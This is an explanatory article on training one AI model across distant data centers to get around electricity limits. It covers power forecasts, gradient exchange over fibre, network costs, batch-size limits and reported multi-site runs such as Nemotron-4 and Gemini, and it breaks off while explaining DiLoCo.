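# Geographically distributed training as a way around power limits on AI scaling

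## How much power would a training run need, and why spread it over several places?

Geographically distributed training means training one AI model in several data centers at once, far enough apart to draw on different parts of the electricity grid. It attracts interest because the largest AI models need more electricity every year, and any single place can supply only so much. In August 2024, the research institute Epoch AI argued in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* that developers could get around local power limits by spreading a training run across the United States.

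A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data by adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers. Specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), process a batch of data, measure the error in the model's predictions, and compute a gradient, which has one number per parameter showing how to change that parameter to reduce the error. The chips then adjust the parameters slightly and start on the next batch. Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Recent leading models took about 1e26 FLOP, or 1 followed by 26 zeros.

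A training run can be split between distant sites because it proceeds batch by batch. Under data parallelism, each site holds a full copy of the model, processes its part of every batch and shares its gradient with the other sites. All of them then apply the same combined adjustment. The sites have to communicate only once per batch, though long-distance links must still be able to carry that traffic. Here, "distributed training" means a run of this kind directed by one organisation, and "decentralised training" means a run on computers with many owners, usually joined by the public internet. (Epoch AI's later work uses "decentralized" for the first of these.) A campus is a group of data center buildings, on one site or close together, that share a local power supply.

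Power is the rate of energy use, measured at this scale in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. One gigawatt serves around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A developer can lower the power a run needs by letting it take longer, even if the electricity bill stays the same.

### From 27 megawatts to 6 gigawatts

Epoch AI's 2024 estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs with about 4e25 FLOP. Each H100 is rated at 700 watts. The rest of the server and the network nearly double that, and cooling and power distribution add about a fifth to that total, bringing it to roughly 1,700 watts per GPU. The 16,000 GPUs together need 27 megawatts (MW), as much as 23,000 American households use on average.

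The computation used in leading runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a run in 2030 would use 2e29 FLOP, 5,000 times as much as the Llama run. Power would grow by much less. Operations per watt had been rising 28% a year, which compounds to a factor of about 4 over six years. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers should give another factor of 2, since an H100 does roughly twice as many operations per second in the shorter format. Runs had also been lengthening by 20% a year, so a 2030 run would last about three times as long as Llama's 72 days. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24. The 2030 run would therefore need a little over 200 times Llama's 27 MW, or about 6 GW.

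The last of those factors, longer runs, is somewhat doubtful. Better chips and shorter number formats reduce the electricity a run uses, while a longer run spreads the same use over more time. A developer racing a competitor may well prefer to finish sooner. If runs did not get longer, the same calculation would give 17 GW.

Epoch AI revisited the forecast a year later with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), and the result again depended heavily on how long training runs last. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) projects that the largest run of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW, up from about 100 MW in early 2025, with power growing 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. Computation grows 4.2 times a year, but hardware gains of 33 to 52% and runs that lengthen by 10 to 20% a year partly offset this. With the weakest offsets, power grows by a factor of 4.2 / (1.33 × 1.10), or 2.9, a year. Run length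 is expected to grow more slowly than before because many runs already exceed 100 days, and earlier work by Sevilla and colleagues found that a run longer than 14 or 15 months would be outperformed by one that started later, with better chips and methods, and finished on the same day. Slower growth in run length could also hold computation down, in which case power would follow its older, slower trend.

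A third projection, based on Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers, extends a yearly doubling of power to reach 9 GW for the largest machine of 2030. The three figures are close, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one institute contributed to all of them and each extends much the same trend. Epoch AI also acknowledged that the 4 to 16 GW forecast doesn't account for whether anyone can deliver the electricity.

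### What one campus or one country could supply

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a single campus could draw 1 to 5 GW by 2030, enough for training runs of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. The low end is close to a contract Amazon held for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania data centers. The high end comes from press reports of a 5 GW campus that OpenAI and Microsoft were discussing. There was little evidence to support a higher estimate. The largest US power plant, the Grand Coulee Dam, has a capacity of 6.8 GW, and long-term contracts probably tie up much of the output of the big existing plants. Northern Virginia, the largest data center hub in the United States, had nearly 300 data centers with a combined peak capacity of 5 GW. Its utilities' plans would raise that to about 10 GW by 2030, so a single 10 GW campus would need as much power as all the data centers in the region.

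A 5 GW campus, though, is only slightly too small to meet a demand of 6 GW. According to the same 2024 estimate, it could complete a 2e29 FLOP run alone if the run lasted more than 300 days. So the case for spreading training over several sites depends on campuses ending up well below 5 GW, or on developers wanting to train faster or go beyond the trend.

The national estimate of power available for AI is projected data center capacity minus what other uses will need. US data centers were drawing a little over 20 GW on average, typically about half their rated capacity, so total capacity was about 40 GW. Growth of 15% a year would take that to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses, such as web services and cloud computing, would grow from 37 GW to about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI, ten times the 3 GW of late 2023. The best-equipped company might hold 33% of this, based on Google's estimated share of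 AI chips, and might commit 80% of its holding to training when a big run starts. One run could then use about 8 GW, or 26% of the AI capacity.

Epoch AI put an 80% confidence interval of 2 to 45 GW around that number, which corresponds to 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP. To reproduce this width, the table holds non-AI use at 60 GW and varies two of the other inputs within the ranges Epoch AI considered plausible: growth in total capacity and the share of AI capacity that one run can get.

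| Growth per year | US total, 2030 | Left for AI | One run at 16% | One run at 26% | One run at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71 GW | 11 GW | 2 GW | 3 GW | 4 GW |
| 15% | 93 GW | 33 GW | 5 GW | 9 GW | 13 GW |
| 30% | 193 GW | 133 GW | 21 GW | 35 GW | 53 GW |

(The middle row is slightly above the published 30 and 8 GW, which use rounder numbers.) The growth rate has the largest effect. Raising it from 10% to 30% increases the power left for AI twelvefold, while the company's share changes the result by a factor of two and a half. Some forecasts had non-AI demand growing at 11% a year instead of 8%, which would absorb about another 9 GW and leave almost nothing for AI in the top row.

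Distributed training lets a single run use all 8 GW that one company's data centers would have anyway, but it doesn't add to the supply of electricity. At the bottom of the range, the pooled supply is no larger than one decent campus would have. Getting more requires building power stations, which Epoch AI thought a determined developer could do with three to five years' notice. It estimated that power would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030. The grid is a bigger obstacle than money, since new transmission lines typically take about ten years.

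The central figure of 30 GW for American AI now looks low. AI data centers worldwide had reached roughly that capacity by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. In the joint forecast with EPRI, more than 50 GW in the United States was plausible by 2030, and Anthropic expected the country's AI sector to need at least 50 GW by 2028. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. A 26% share of 50 or 100 GW would be 13 or 26 GW. However, these are mostly projections of how much power AI companies will want, and they may not be able to get that much connected.

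### The case for many sites

In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (October 2025), Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov describe a 10 GW training run spread over data centers beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, from Illinois to Pennsylvania to Georgia. The sites would be connected by 4,800 km of optical fibre. Each plant has between 300 and 800 MW of unused capacity, so the run could use generators that already exist. Utilities build for the hours of highest demand, and a good part of their equipment stands idle for much of the year.

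The spare capacity of the listed plants adds up to 10.03 GW, so losing any one of them would take the run below its target. That total is also an average over the year. Rock Springs in Maryland, which has the most spare capacity, generates only 2% of what it could, but it runs when the local grid is short of power. A data center next door would have to cut back at those times or find power elsewhere. Sevilla and Troynikov use the plants as a proxy for the power available nearby and do not expect these particular plants to supply that much.

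Norris and colleagues found that the American grid could take on 76 GW of new data centers if these reduced their load for the equivalent of about 22 hours a year, or 0.25% of the time. Ostrovsky objects that if even this small reduction were easy, data centers would already be making it.

Using several sites also reduces the financial risk to utilities. A utility that builds lines and substations for one enormous data center takes the loss if AI demand falls or the tenant goes bankrupt, and it could more easily find new customers for several smaller loads. A single 10 GW load uses more power than some entire US states, and sudden swings in it would endanger grid stability. The strongest US transmission corridors carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances, so a 10 GW campus on grid power would need new corridors. A network of sites can also grow beyond the original plan by adding another data center.

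Epoch AI also mentions the queue for grid connections, where requests of 200 MW or more take over 55 months. Splitting 10 GW into 23 requests might avoid a negotiation that no utility would enter, but it would not avoid this wait, because even the smallest site in the 23-plant example has about 307 MW. Avoiding it would require more than fifty sites, each under 200 MW.

### The case for one campus

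Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single large campus if they have the choice. Each long-distance link adds a point of failure during a run. Engineers have to save the model's state, schedule work and keep copies of the model synchronised across sites of different sizes. Companies that build in many places also have to deal with many permitting regimes, find skilled labour in each place and get permits for fibre that crosses state lines. A campus can use any training method that works between distant sites, and it might be the only place to use a future method that needs heavier communication.

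The resulting prediction is that developers will secure the largest sites they can, up to several gigawatts, and distribute runs mainly when they need more than 10 GW, using sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. The prediction is rather vague about runs that are too large for the biggest available campus but need less than 10 GW. At the time, the developer Crusoe was already advertising a 1.8 GW project in Wyoming with room to grow to 10 GW, so the threshold may move.

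Events since then fit the first half of the prediction. In late November 2026, the largest AI data center that Epoch AI tracked was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1,246 MW. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves Anthropic, had 1,037 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. These figures cover only computing equipment (IT power). Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50%, which puts Colossus 2 at roughly 1.5 to 1.9 GW. Epoch AI and EPRI had expected training runs of 1 to 2 GW by 2028, so a site of that size arrived early. But three companies use Colossus 2, so its total capacity doesn't show how much power a single training run uses.

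Colossus 2 was also built quickly. Workers began clearing the land in February 2025, and by June 2026 the site had 946 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). The company did this by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was quicker there. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center that would generate more than a gigawatt off the grid, and treated this as a reason to doubt that on-site power could supply a very large campus. Eight months later, Colossus 2 had enough generation for about 900 MW of computing equipment, not counting cooling. This makes the objection much weaker at one gigawatt, but it may still hold at 5 or 10 GW because the gas has to arrive through a pipeline.

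Construction plans for the next two years fall short of the recent growth trend. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest campus under construction, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028. Its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The single-site record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued from Colossus 2's present size, the record would pass 4 GW by the middle of 2028, nearly twice what the Wisconsin site will have. The gap could be an early sign that local limits are slowing growth. It could equally arise because the figures include only projects already under construction, since a site can go from bare ground to almost a gigawatt in sixteen months, as Colossus 2 did.

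### Is power the bottleneck at all?

Analysts disagree about how scarce electricity is. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* assumes that electricity constrains American computing capacity more tightly than anything else. Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025) that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky gives reasons for the same view. Energy costs little compared with the chips it powers, so a company that can afford the chips can pay to overcome most obstacles to powering them. Gas turbines are quick to install, and xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI) brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. Solar power can also contribute, although today's batteries run down after a few hours.

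Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but has trouble getting it to them. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) agrees that the grid cannot add capacity fast enough, and concludes that the largest developers will have to generate their own power on site. Both describe a delivery problem, but they favour different remedies. Putting a data center beside each existing plant and linking them makes sense if those plants have power that the wires cannot move, but a developer that can install turbines next to its own buildings can keep enlarging one campus and has less need of distant sites. Distributed training is therefore one of several ways around a slow grid, and it has to compete with gas on cost and speed.

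Neither turbines nor fibre removes the need for public consent. Latitude Media's *As ChatGPT turns three, something is amiss at the AI-energy nexus* cites a count by the firm Data Center Watch, which found that local opposition had delayed or blocked at least 16 projects worth a combined $64 billion. Officials in Georgia, Illinois, Tennessee, Missouri and Idaho had considered moratoriums on new data centers.

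Opposition of this kind is a bigger problem for a plan that needs many host communities. If each of 23 towns had a 95% chance of approving, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would approve is only 31%, and the fibre route needs its own permits. But a developer refused by one of the 23 loses about 4% of its power and can look for another town, while a refusal at the site of a 10 GW campus stops the whole project.

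## Can distant data centers exchange updates fast enough?

Pooling power from many sites helps only if they can combine their gradients quickly enough to keep the chips busy. This depends on the network's latency and bandwidth. Latency is the time a signal takes to travel between sites, however much data it carries. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, so a signal takes 5 milliseconds (ms) to travel 1,000 km. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second, measured here in terabits per second (Tbps, trillions of bits per second) or petabits per second (Pbps, thousands of Tbps).

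Most methods of splitting a model across chips in one building are too slow to use between distant sites. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each matrix multiplication and must exchange results after every one or two. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* counts four exchanges per layer for every batch, or 480 for a model with 120 layers. These take about 4 ms between neighbouring chips, at 9 microseconds each, but would take 26 seconds over links with a latency of 55 ms. Data parallelism needs only one exchange per batch, so it is the method that suits distant sites, though each site can still use the others internally.

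### The ring all-reduce

Engineers call this exchange an all-reduce. Each site starts with only its own gradient and ends with the combined gradient of all the sites. If every site sent its gradient to every other, traffic would grow quickly with the number of sites. Connecting the sites in a ring, each with two neighbours, avoids this. Each site cuts its gradient into as many chunks as there are sites. It passes one chunk to the next site, which adds its own numbers for that chunk and passes the sum on. With M sites, every chunk includes a contribution from every site after M − 1 such steps. The sites then pass the finished chunks around the ring again until each site has the whole combined gradient.

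Each step moves 1/M of the gradient over each link, and there are 2(M − 1) steps. A link therefore carries 1.5 times the size of the gradient with four sites, 1.9 times with 23, and never more than twice, however many sites there are. But a longer ring increases latency, because the data has to go around it twice.

### The ceilings calculated in 2024

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI assumed an 11,000 km loop of fibre joining all the major US data center hubs, a deliberately long route. One trip around the loop takes 55 ms. Each update requires two trips, or 110 ms, so a 300-day training run has time for 240 million updates. Epoch AI also assumed batches of 60 million tokens (a token is a piece of text, about three quarters of a word), the size rumoured for OpenAI's GPT-4. At that batch size, the run could process 1.4e16 tokens in total.

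As rules of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and a model makes the best use of a given amount of computation with about 20 tokens per parameter (the "Chinchilla" rule). By these rules, 1.4e16 tokens suit a model with 700 trillion parameters, which takes 6e31 FLOP to train. This is 300 times the 2e29 FLOP that the trend implies for 2030, so latency alone would not prevent a training run of the size expected in 2030.

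Bandwidth is a tighter one. Epoch AI gives the time per exchange as

t = 2 × N × 8 / F + 2 × t_L

where N is the number of parameters, 8 is the number of bits used for each, F is the bandwidth of a link in bits per second and t_L is the time for one trip around the ring. For a model with 16 trillion parameters and links that each use a single 51.2 Tbps switch, the best available in 2024, the exchange takes about 5 seconds. Over 300 days that leaves room for some 5 million updates and 3e14 tokens, about what the Chinchilla rule prescribes for a model of this size. The largest run is then 3e28 FLOP, well short of the trend.

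The calculation becomes simpler if latency is small enough to ignore. Each exchange then takes 16 × N / F seconds, so a run lasting T seconds has time for T × F / (16 × N) updates. Multiplying by the batch size B gives the number of tokens, and multiplying that by 6 × N gives FLOP. The model size cancels out:

largest run = 0.375 × T × B × F

The ceiling is proportional to the length of the run, the batch size and the bandwidth. The Chinchilla rule only determines which model to train at that ceiling.

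Increasing bandwidth mostly requires installing more equipment. Epoch AI thought, based on the B4 network that connects Google's data centers, that 8 to 32 switches per link should be achievable, and it projected that a single switch would carry 380 to 850 Tbps by 2030. It settled on 4 to 20 Pbps per link, which raises the cap to between 3e29 and 2e31 FLOP. For a 300-day run, the simplified formula gives a narrower range of 2e30 to 1e31 FLOP. The published range is wider partly because it covers runs of two to nine months. A two-month run at 4 Pbps, with latency included, gives the lower bound of 3e29 FLOP.

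These ceilings assume that communication fills the whole run, so a network could support a run at the ceiling without slowing it down only if every exchange overlapped fully with computation. Without overlap, such a run would have no time left to compute. A run that needs a twentieth of its ceiling keeps the links busy for a twentieth of the time.

The trend run of 2e29 FLOP is far enough below the ceiling to be practical. It would train a model of about 41 trillion parameters. With 60-million-token batches over 300 days, each batch would take 1.9 seconds to compute. Exchanging updates would take another 0.27 seconds at 4 Pbps or 0.14 seconds at 20 Pbps, lengthening the run by 14% or 8% if communication did not overlap with computation. At 20 Pbps, most of the delay is latency, which extra fibre would do little to reduce.

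### The 10 GW design of 2025

In its October 2025 study, Epoch AI required each exchange to take no more than 5% as long as the computation for a batch. Even if exchanges never overlapped with computation, a run that would take 100 days on one campus would take at most 105. "Modest efficiency cost" here means up to 5% more time than running the same batches in one place.

The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, of which only 4 trillion are active for any one token, and it trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. This takes about 5e28 FLOP, which the 3.7 million GPUs at the 23 sites could deliver in 100 days at 30% of their peak speed. Such a model puts a heavy load on the network because the sites have to exchange a gradient for all 72 trillion parameters, while the computation depends on the 4 trillion active ones. At a given bandwidth, the ceiling is 18 times lower than for a model that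 uses all its parameters on every token.

With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run needs 1.8 million updates, so each batch gets about 4.8 seconds of computation. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is 1.15 petabits. The sites exchange it over a bidirectional ring, where sums travel both ways around, meet in the middle and spread back out. This takes one trip instead of two, and each link carries about one full gradient in each direction. The transfer takes 0.19 seconds at 6 Pbps, and the 4,800 km of fibre add 24 ms. The total is about 0.22 seconds, or 4.5% of the computing time.

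Switching adds only 28 microseconds per site and resending damaged data adds about a millisecond, so neither matters much. The real delay should also be below 4.5%, because each site computes its gradient from the last layer back to the first and can send the numbers for the last layers while it is still working on the earlier ones.

A link of 6 Pbps has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable that carries 200 Tbps. The servers could handle this rate because the smallest of the 23 sites would have network ports for 44 Pbps in total, enough for two such links and its internal traffic. Over the public internet, an office connection of 10 Gbps (billions of bits per second) with 100 ms of latency could send in one second the gradient of a model with only 560 million parameters.

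### What the network would cost

Epoch AI estimates that this network would cost $410 million. About $290 million is for the fibre, most of it for digging, at $53,000 per kilometre. The other $120 million would buy about 240 switches for each site. Building the data centers would cost $90 billion and filling them with servers another $150 billion, so the network would add less than 1% to construction costs.

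However, the list of costs leaves out optical transceivers, the devices that turn electrical signals into light and back. A 6 Pbps link consists of 7,500 channels of 800 Gbps, and each channel needs a transceiver at both ends, so the 23 links would need 345,000 of them. Every $1,000 in the price of a transceiver therefore adds $345 million, nearly as much as all the listed costs combined. The network would exceed 1% of construction costs if transceivers cost more than about $1,400 each, and those that work over the 200 km between neighbouring sites could well cost more than that. At $10,000 each, the network would cost $3.9 billion, or about 4% of construction costs.

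The estimate also leaves out amplifiers, which boost the light along the way. Epoch AI thought they would add only $500 to $1,000 per kilometre, or up to $4.8 million. If that price is for a single pair of fibres, amplifiers for the 120 pairs in the design would cost between $290 million and $580 million.

The MAREA undersea cable cost $165 million for 6,000 km, according to Epoch AI. At the same price per unit of capacity and distance, the 10 GW network would cost about $4 billion. An undersea cable is an imperfect comparison, but this estimate, like the transceiver calculation, suggests that "less than 1%" is probably too low and that the network would still be a small part of a project costing $240 billion.

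### How large can a batch be?

The batch size matters much more than the price of the network. The design's batch size of 1.1 billion tokens is an extrapolation. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which Epoch AI mentions for comparison, was trained with batches of at most 63 million tokens. The same computers would process a batch of that size in 0.27 seconds. The exchange would still take 0.22 seconds, because the size of a gradient doesn't depend on the size of the batch, so the run would take about 80% longer if the exchange didn't overlap with computation. No amount of bandwidth could meet the 5% target, which would allow 14 ms per exchange, because a signal takes 24 ms just to travel around the ring.

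Developers can use larger batches to reduce the number of updates, but only up to a point. A gradient computed from a few examples is a noisy estimate of the best adjustment, and averaging over more examples makes it more accurate. At first, doubling the batch halves the number of updates needed, but more data per update adds little once the gradient is already accurate. The critical batch size marks the region where these diminishing returns begin.

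The figure of 1.1 billion comes from Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*. This team at the chip company Cerebras trained about 400 language models, varying the batch size, and worked out how many tokens each batch size needed to reach the same quality. The results roughly follow the equation

tokens needed = minimum × (1 + batch size / critical batch size)

and the critical size grows a little more slowly than the square root of the number of training tokens. For 2,000 trillion tokens, the fitted law gives 1.1 billion.

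By this definition, a run at the critical batch size needs twice as many tokens as one with very small batches. The model would learn no more from the design's 2,000 trillion tokens than from about 1,000 trillion in small batches. The 5% delay doesn't include this loss, because it is the difference between two runs with the same batch size. A single campus with millions of chips would also have reason to accept the loss, since it needs large batches to keep the chips busy. In 2024, Epoch AI considered faster growth in batch size the most promising way past the communication limits inside a single cluster.

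The law has decent support at moderate scale. Using different data and methods, Zhang and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows with training data at almost the same rate. Bergsma and colleagues also compared their law with an older attempt to train BERT, an early language model, with very large batches. The law predicts a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens for that run, and the BERT researchers had seen no further speedup when they moved to 16.8 million.

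The extrapolation is still enormous. The largest models in the experiments had 3.3 billion parameters, and the longest run used 549 billion tokens. The 10 GW design would use more than 3,600 times as many tokens. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) compares four published laws for a related quantity, the batch size that gives the best model for a fixed number of tokens. Extended to 2,000 trillion tokens, the laws predict batch sizes from 45 million to 2.9 billion.

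Recent large models narrow the gap somewhat. DeepSeek raised its batches to 94.4 million tokens in a run of 33 trillion, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and used 100.6 million throughout a run of 45 trillion, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Both batches are about half the critical sizes that the Cerebras law predicts for runs of these lengths, which are about 170 and 196 million. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) used the largest batch among these models, 134 million tokens, to train Trinity Large on 17 trillion, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*. That is slightly above the predicted critical size of about 125 million. The 10 GW design would need a batch eight times larger than Trinity Large's.

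These three models also used a newer optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into an adjustment. Sirovatka and colleagues say that Muon, the one they used, allows a larger critical batch size than AdamW, the usual choice, which was used in the Cerebras experiments. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) tested this at Nvidia in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, on runs of 1 and 3 trillion tokens. Muon and a similar optimizer, SOAP, used data efficiently with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW's results got worse. Under the Cerebras law, the critical batch size for such runs would be only 34 to 56 million tokens.

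Models that activate only some of their parameters may also tolerate large batches better. They send each token to a few of many "experts", so if a model uses 8 of its 256 experts for each token, each expert processes only about 3% of the batch. Khona and colleagues point out that the parts that process every token still limit the batch size. Both findings favour the 10 GW design, although none of these experiments used a batch anywhere near a billion tokens.

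The table shows how batch size affects the 10 GW run. It assumes 6 Pbps links, no overlap and a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. The last column compares the run with an ideal one that uses tiny batches and exchanges gradients instantly, a standard that a single campus would not meet either.

| Batch size (tokens) | Computation per batch | Delay from exchange | Extra tokens needed | Total extra time |
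|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 million (DeepSeek-V3) | 0.27 s | 79% | 6% | 90% |
| 134 million (Trinity Large) | 0.58 s | 37% | 12% | 54% |
| 220 million | 0.95 s | 23% | 20% | 47% |
| 1.1 billion (the 2025 design) | 4.75 s | 4.5% | 100% | 109% |

Larger batches shorten the delay from communication but waste more data. On these assumptions, the best batch size is around 220 million tokens, and the one that meets the 5% target is the worst of the four overall. But the equation from Cerebras may overstate the waste from large batches. Schaipp finds that developers can use about twice the ideal batch size while wasting no more than 5% of their computation. His own law puts the ideal at roughly 300 million tokens for this run. A batch of 600 million tokens would then add about 8% for communication and 5% for waste, which is close to what Epoch AI promised.

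Overlapping communication with computation would improve all of these figures. With complete overlap, even 63-million-token batches would cause no delay, since the 0.22 seconds of communication would fit within the 0.27 seconds of computation. In practice, a site can't send a layer's gradient before computing it, so some of the delay would remain. Faster links of 20 Pbps would cut the delay with Trinity Large's batch size from 37% to 14%, but would require more than three times as many transceivers. Low-communication training, in which sites work alone for many steps between exchanges, would reduce the traffic.

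## What has been trained across separate sites so far?

Google has trained leading models in several data centers at once since 2023, but it hasn't published how far apart the data centers were. The runs known to have spanned long distances were tests with fewer chips or much smaller models. The table lists the main cases, with a dash for unknown figures.

| Run | Distance | Link speed | Parameters | Compared with one site | Kind |
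|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (Google, 2023) | – | – | – | – | Frontier run |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google, 2025) | – | – | – | – | Frontier run |
| Llama 4 (Meta, 2025) | Under 20 km | – | – | – | Frontier run |
| Nemotron-4 (NVIDIA, 2025) | 1,000 km | – | 340 billion | Up to 4% slower | Test |
| Fairwater (Microsoft, 2025) | 1,100 km | – | No model named | – | Announced capability |
| Muse Wonder (Meta, 2026) | One campus | – | – | – | Frontier run |
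| Decoupled DiLoCo (Google DeepMind, 2026) | Four US regions | 2–5 Gbps | 12 billion | About the same speed | Test |
| Core Automation (2026) | 14,500 km | 25 Gbps | 32 billion | – | Test, reported second-hand |

Google, Meta and NVIDIA trained synchronously, exchanging gradients after every batch. This produces essentially the same model as training in one place, so distance can only slow training down. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo change how the model learns, so they also need evidence that the resulting model is as good.

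### Frontier runs over short distances

Google trained Gemini Ultra on TPUs, its own AI chips. According to *Gemini* (2023), the company split the model across the chips within each "SuperPod", a large block of closely connected TPUs, and used data parallelism across SuperPods in different data centers. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same arrangement with newer pods of 8,960 chips each.

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports these runs' goodput, the share of computing time spent on useful training rather than lost to failures and waiting. Goodput was 97% for the first Gemini generation and 93% for Gemini 2.5, which was trained at a larger scale. When some chips failed during Gemini 2.5's training, the system carried on without them after tens of seconds, at about 97% of its normal speed. Without this "elasticity", it would have waited ten minutes or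 more for working machines.

Neither figure measures how much distance slows training. Google defines goodput relative to the system's normal operating speed, so a slow link between data centers would reduce that speed and leave goodput unchanged.

The distances may also have been short. Analysts at SemiAnalysis identified two regions where Google groups its largest AI data centers, one in Ohio and one in Iowa and Nebraska. In the second, three sites are about 15 miles (24 km) apart and a fourth is about 50 miles (80 km) away. If the Gemini runs stayed within such a region, they show that synchronous training works across separate data centers, but not that it can pool power from distant parts of the grid.

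Meta trained Llama 4 across an even smaller area. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training used more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings, with data parallelism between buildings. The links between buildings could carry only a third to an eighth of the traffic that the equipment inside could send. For 99% of the traffic, latency between buildings was at most 85 microseconds, the time light takes to travel 17 km through fibre.

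Li and colleagues expect that Meta will next have to spread training over much longer distances, across regions that may be more than 200 km apart. They write that power demand and grid constraints prevent one location from supporting hundreds of thousands of GPUs in a single synchronous run. To prepare, they built a test network with up to 500 km of fibre on spools.

Li and colleagues found that, between buildings, data parallelism works better for models that use all their parameters on every token, while pipeline parallelism works better for models with many experts. Data parallelism's traffic grows with the total number of parameters. In pipeline parallelism, each site holds some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next site, so traffic doesn't grow with the number of experts. This complicates the case for using data parallelism to train models with many experts,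 such as the one Epoch AI's 10 GW design assumes. But pipelines tolerate latency less well, so their advantage may shrink over long distances.

Meanwhile, Meta kept enlarging a single campus. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company trained its Muse models, including the frontier model Muse Wonder, in the first phase of Prometheus, a group of interconnected buildings in New Albany, Ohio. By October 2026 Prometheus had hundreds of thousands of GPUs working as one machine, a scale that Meta's own engineers (Li and colleagues) had described five months earlier as too much for one location. Meta plans about a million GPUs there. Power limits had not yet pushed it into several regions, though they still may.

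### Two sites 1,000 km apart

NVIDIA made the clearest measurement of how much distance slows training. In 2025 the company trained Nemotron-4, a language model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in a Chicago data center. It then repeated the run with half the GPUs in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The two-site run was over 96% as fast as the single-site run. The GPUs did useful arithmetic at 49% of their theoretical peak, compared with 51% at the single site.

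NVIDIA achieved this by exchanging gradients in three stages. The GPUs in each data center first add up their gradients, with each GPU keeping one part of the sum. The two data centers then combine their sums over the long link, and each shares the result among its own GPUs. The long link therefore carries one combined gradient per site instead of one for every copy of the model. The software also overlaps these exchanges with computation.

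Signals took 21 ms for the round trip, about twice as long as light needs to travel 1,000 km through straight fibre and back. Detours and equipment presumably account for the difference. Doubling the latency in Epoch AI's 10 GW design would do little harm, since 48 ms is 1% of the computing time for each batch.

NVIDIA's account omits the link's bandwidth. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is 5.4 terabits, which would take 14 seconds to send at 400 Gbps but 1.4 seconds at 4 Tbps. Without the bandwidth, the test shows that a long synchronous link can work but not what it takes to build one. The test was also small, drawing around 5 MW in total if each GPU needed about 1,700 watts, as in the Llama 3.1 estimate. That is 1/2,000 of the 10 GW design.

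Microsoft has built the physical network for training across sites at a much larger scale. In November 2025 it announced that its new Fairwater data center in Atlanta was connected to the Fairwater site in Wisconsin, about 700 miles (1,100 km) away. Microsoft says in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that it uses separate sites because of the availability of land and power. The company has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre for the network and plans to connect more sites.

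The announcement describes a network of sites working on a single training job, and Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, said developers now need to train across several regions. But neither this account nor Microsoft's *Infinite scale* names a model that trained in both places, so Fairwater is an announced capability, not a documented pretraining run. *Infinite scale* also describes using the network to divide different kinds of work among sites. A company could use the network heavily for that purpose without ever splitting one pretraining run.

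*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft trained the latest frontier models on their largest clusters with a new network protocol. The protocol helps a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs survive network failures. That would be useful for training at one site or several, so its use doesn't show whether any run extended to a second site.

### How DiLoCo reduces communication

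Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, in 2023. It works as follows.

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for H batches, using an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW. These are the local steps.
3. Each site subtracts its current parameters from the ones it started with. The sites then average these differences.
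4. A second, "outer" optimizer treats the average difference as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared model. Every site takes over the result and starts again.

With M sites, the quantity that they compute in the third step is

average change = (1/M) × sum over all sites of (parameters at last exchange − parameters now)

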